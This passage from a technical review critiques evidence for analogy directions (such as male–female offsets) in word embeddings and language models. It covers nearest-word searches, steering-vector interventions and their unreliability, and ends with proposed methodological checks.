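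Feucht and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, a filter built from all attention heads, and the model's own answers after five examples, but they don't include a no-offset baseline such as Linzen's only-b. If "Beijing" is the closest word to "China" in the filtered states, the offset does little more than push "China" itself out of first place. The filter is still a real finding, because its heads were chosen using a different task and not to make the analogies work. It also fits the idea that offsets consist of a shared part and a larger remainder, since discarding some of the remainder makes the shared part easier to see.

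Much higher figures come from a different kind of analogy. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied the method to whole sequences and sentences. They deliberately kept the inputs as candidates, citing criticism of the original test. For small networks that they trained to copy or reverse six numbers, the top answer was right 99.2% of the time among all the sequences in the test. In a simplified example with three numbers, the question is

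(2 1 7) − (3 1 0) + (3 5 0) ≈ (2 5 7)

Both pairs replace a 1 with a 5 in the second position. The sentence pairs likewise replace one occupation with another in "the actor will see the chef". In ModernBERT, a model that produces vectors for text, such offsets had an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

That is far above the 0.2 to 0.3 for inflection and world knowledge in word embeddings, but the comparison isn't fair because the matching sentence pairs swap the same two words, while king : queen and actor : actress share only a relation. The result shows that a model can represent an identical change in nearly the same way in different contexts, not that different male–female pairs have parallel offsets. Zhang and McCoy compare their results with those of a fitted mathematical model, but not with a search that leaves out the offset.

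A language model can also answer analogy questions in words, but its answers are even weaker evidence about its vectors. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave 846 analogy questions to six models and compared their answers with answers collected earlier from people. They then tested how well arithmetic on GloVe vectors predicted both sets of answers. The candidates were about 2.2 million words, and the paper doesn't mention excluding the input words. The top-ranked word matched 6.3% of the models' answers and 4.8% of the people's.

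Liu and colleagues compared the arithmetic with a baseline that omits the offset. The arithmetic captured more of the models' answers than the baseline did among the 80 highest-ranked words, but fewer further down. The study also found that the cosine between the two offsets inside four of the models predicted people's ratings of the analogies at most half as strongly as the same cosine in GloVe did. The models may therefore produce good analogies without representing them as parallel offsets. Ratings are an indirect test, though, and the male–female offsets could still be parallel.

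### Adding a direction and measuring the output

A researcher can add a direction to the model's internal state and measure how the probabilities of "king" and "queen" change, instead of looking for the word nearest to a sum. This test compares only those two words, so there is no list of candidates to restrict. The researcher also doesn't need to exclude "king", because its probability is one of the two being measured.

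Park and colleagues did this with 15 prompts that the model was most likely to continue with "king". They added α × C⁻¹g to the context vector, raising the strength α from 0 to 0.4. Adding the male–female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing how likely "King" was relative to "king". Adding the French–Spanish direction changed neither.

This is less independent of the first test than it looks. By the formula for the ratio of two probabilities, the addition changes log(P(queen | x) / P(king | x)) by exactly

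α × ⟨g, γ(queen) − γ(king)⟩

which is α times the projection of the king–queen offset. The context vector λ(x) has dropped out, so all 15 prompts must shift by the same amount. They amount to one measurement, and that measurement is another projection like those in the plots.

It also lacks the first test's safeguard. The intervention uses the average of all the pairs, and the male–female pairs come from a BATS relation that contains king and queen, so the tested pair probably helped to set the direction. If the 11 offsets were all at right angles to one another and about 90 long, the king–queen offset would have a projection of about 27 on their average simply because it was included in that average. At a strength of 0.4, the intervention would then multiply the ratio of the probability of "queen" to that of "king" by more than 50,000, even though the offsets had no direction in common.

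The lists of most likely next words are more informative because they rank all 32,000 tokens, including "king". After "Long live the", "queen" ranks first at strengths of 0.2 and above, and "king" drops out of the top five. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" ranks first only once the strength reaches 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" never ranks above second, and "woman" comes first. Increasing the strength moves female words up the list whether or not they fit the sentence, much as a longer step does in the offset method.

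At a strength of 0.2, the first word in that last list is "her". It is probably the beginning of "hereditary", since "her" makes little sense after "a" and already ranked fourth before the intervention. Adding the direction seems to have raised it because the pronoun has the same token. Park and colleagues warn that such shared tokens add noise to their directions, and that they can't remove it.

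Adding a vector at an earlier layer is a stronger test, because the remaining layers process the altered state and the result doesn't follow from the definition of the direction. Merullo and colleagues intervened in this way, and so do researchers who use steering vectors. They typically collect pairs of prompts, one that shows some behaviour and one that doesn't, average the differences between the model's internal states, and add that average to the model's state while it generates text.

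Steering works on average but not reliably. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, using a chat version of LLaMA-2. The effect of steering varied from question to question, and earlier studies had found that it can push some answers the wrong way. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual difference vectors had a higher cosine with their average. Measuring how parallel these vectors are therefore gives some warning of when a direction will fail.

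Braun also used seven kinds of prompt to make steering vectors for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction affects the output, but not that it is the only direction for the concept or the one the model normally uses.

### Checks for a claimed direction

These checks would cover most of the faults, whether the vectors come from word2vec or from a language model:

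1. Run the search over the whole vocabulary, with the input words allowed and again with them excluded. Report both accuracies and how often the starting word comes first. A search among only the task's own words needs a separate label, since it leaves out most of the competition.
2. Report a no-offset baseline on the same questions. For a search, this is the nearest permitted neighbour of the starting word. For an intervention, it is the unmodified model, together with a run that adds a random vector of the same length.
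3. Reverse the question. Subtracting the direction from "queen" should lead to "king", and subtracting it from the model's state should make "king" more likely after a prompt that calls for "queen". Accuracy in each direction should appear separately, because an average can hide a failure in one of them.
4. Shuffle the pairs and compare the cosines between their offsets with those of the true pairs. Comparing average projections, or the effect of the average offset, can't detect the matching.
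5. Keep the tested pair out of the average, and out of the choice of layer and strength as well. In the shuffled comparison, both words of a mismatched pair have to be left out, which removes two true pairs from the average.

Park and colleagues have released their code, so these checks would be easy to run on their male–female direction. But that direction has only 11 word pairs, which give 55 cosines between offsets. Each word affects ten of them, so a few unusual words could determine the result. Models that store more words as single tokens would allow a larger test.
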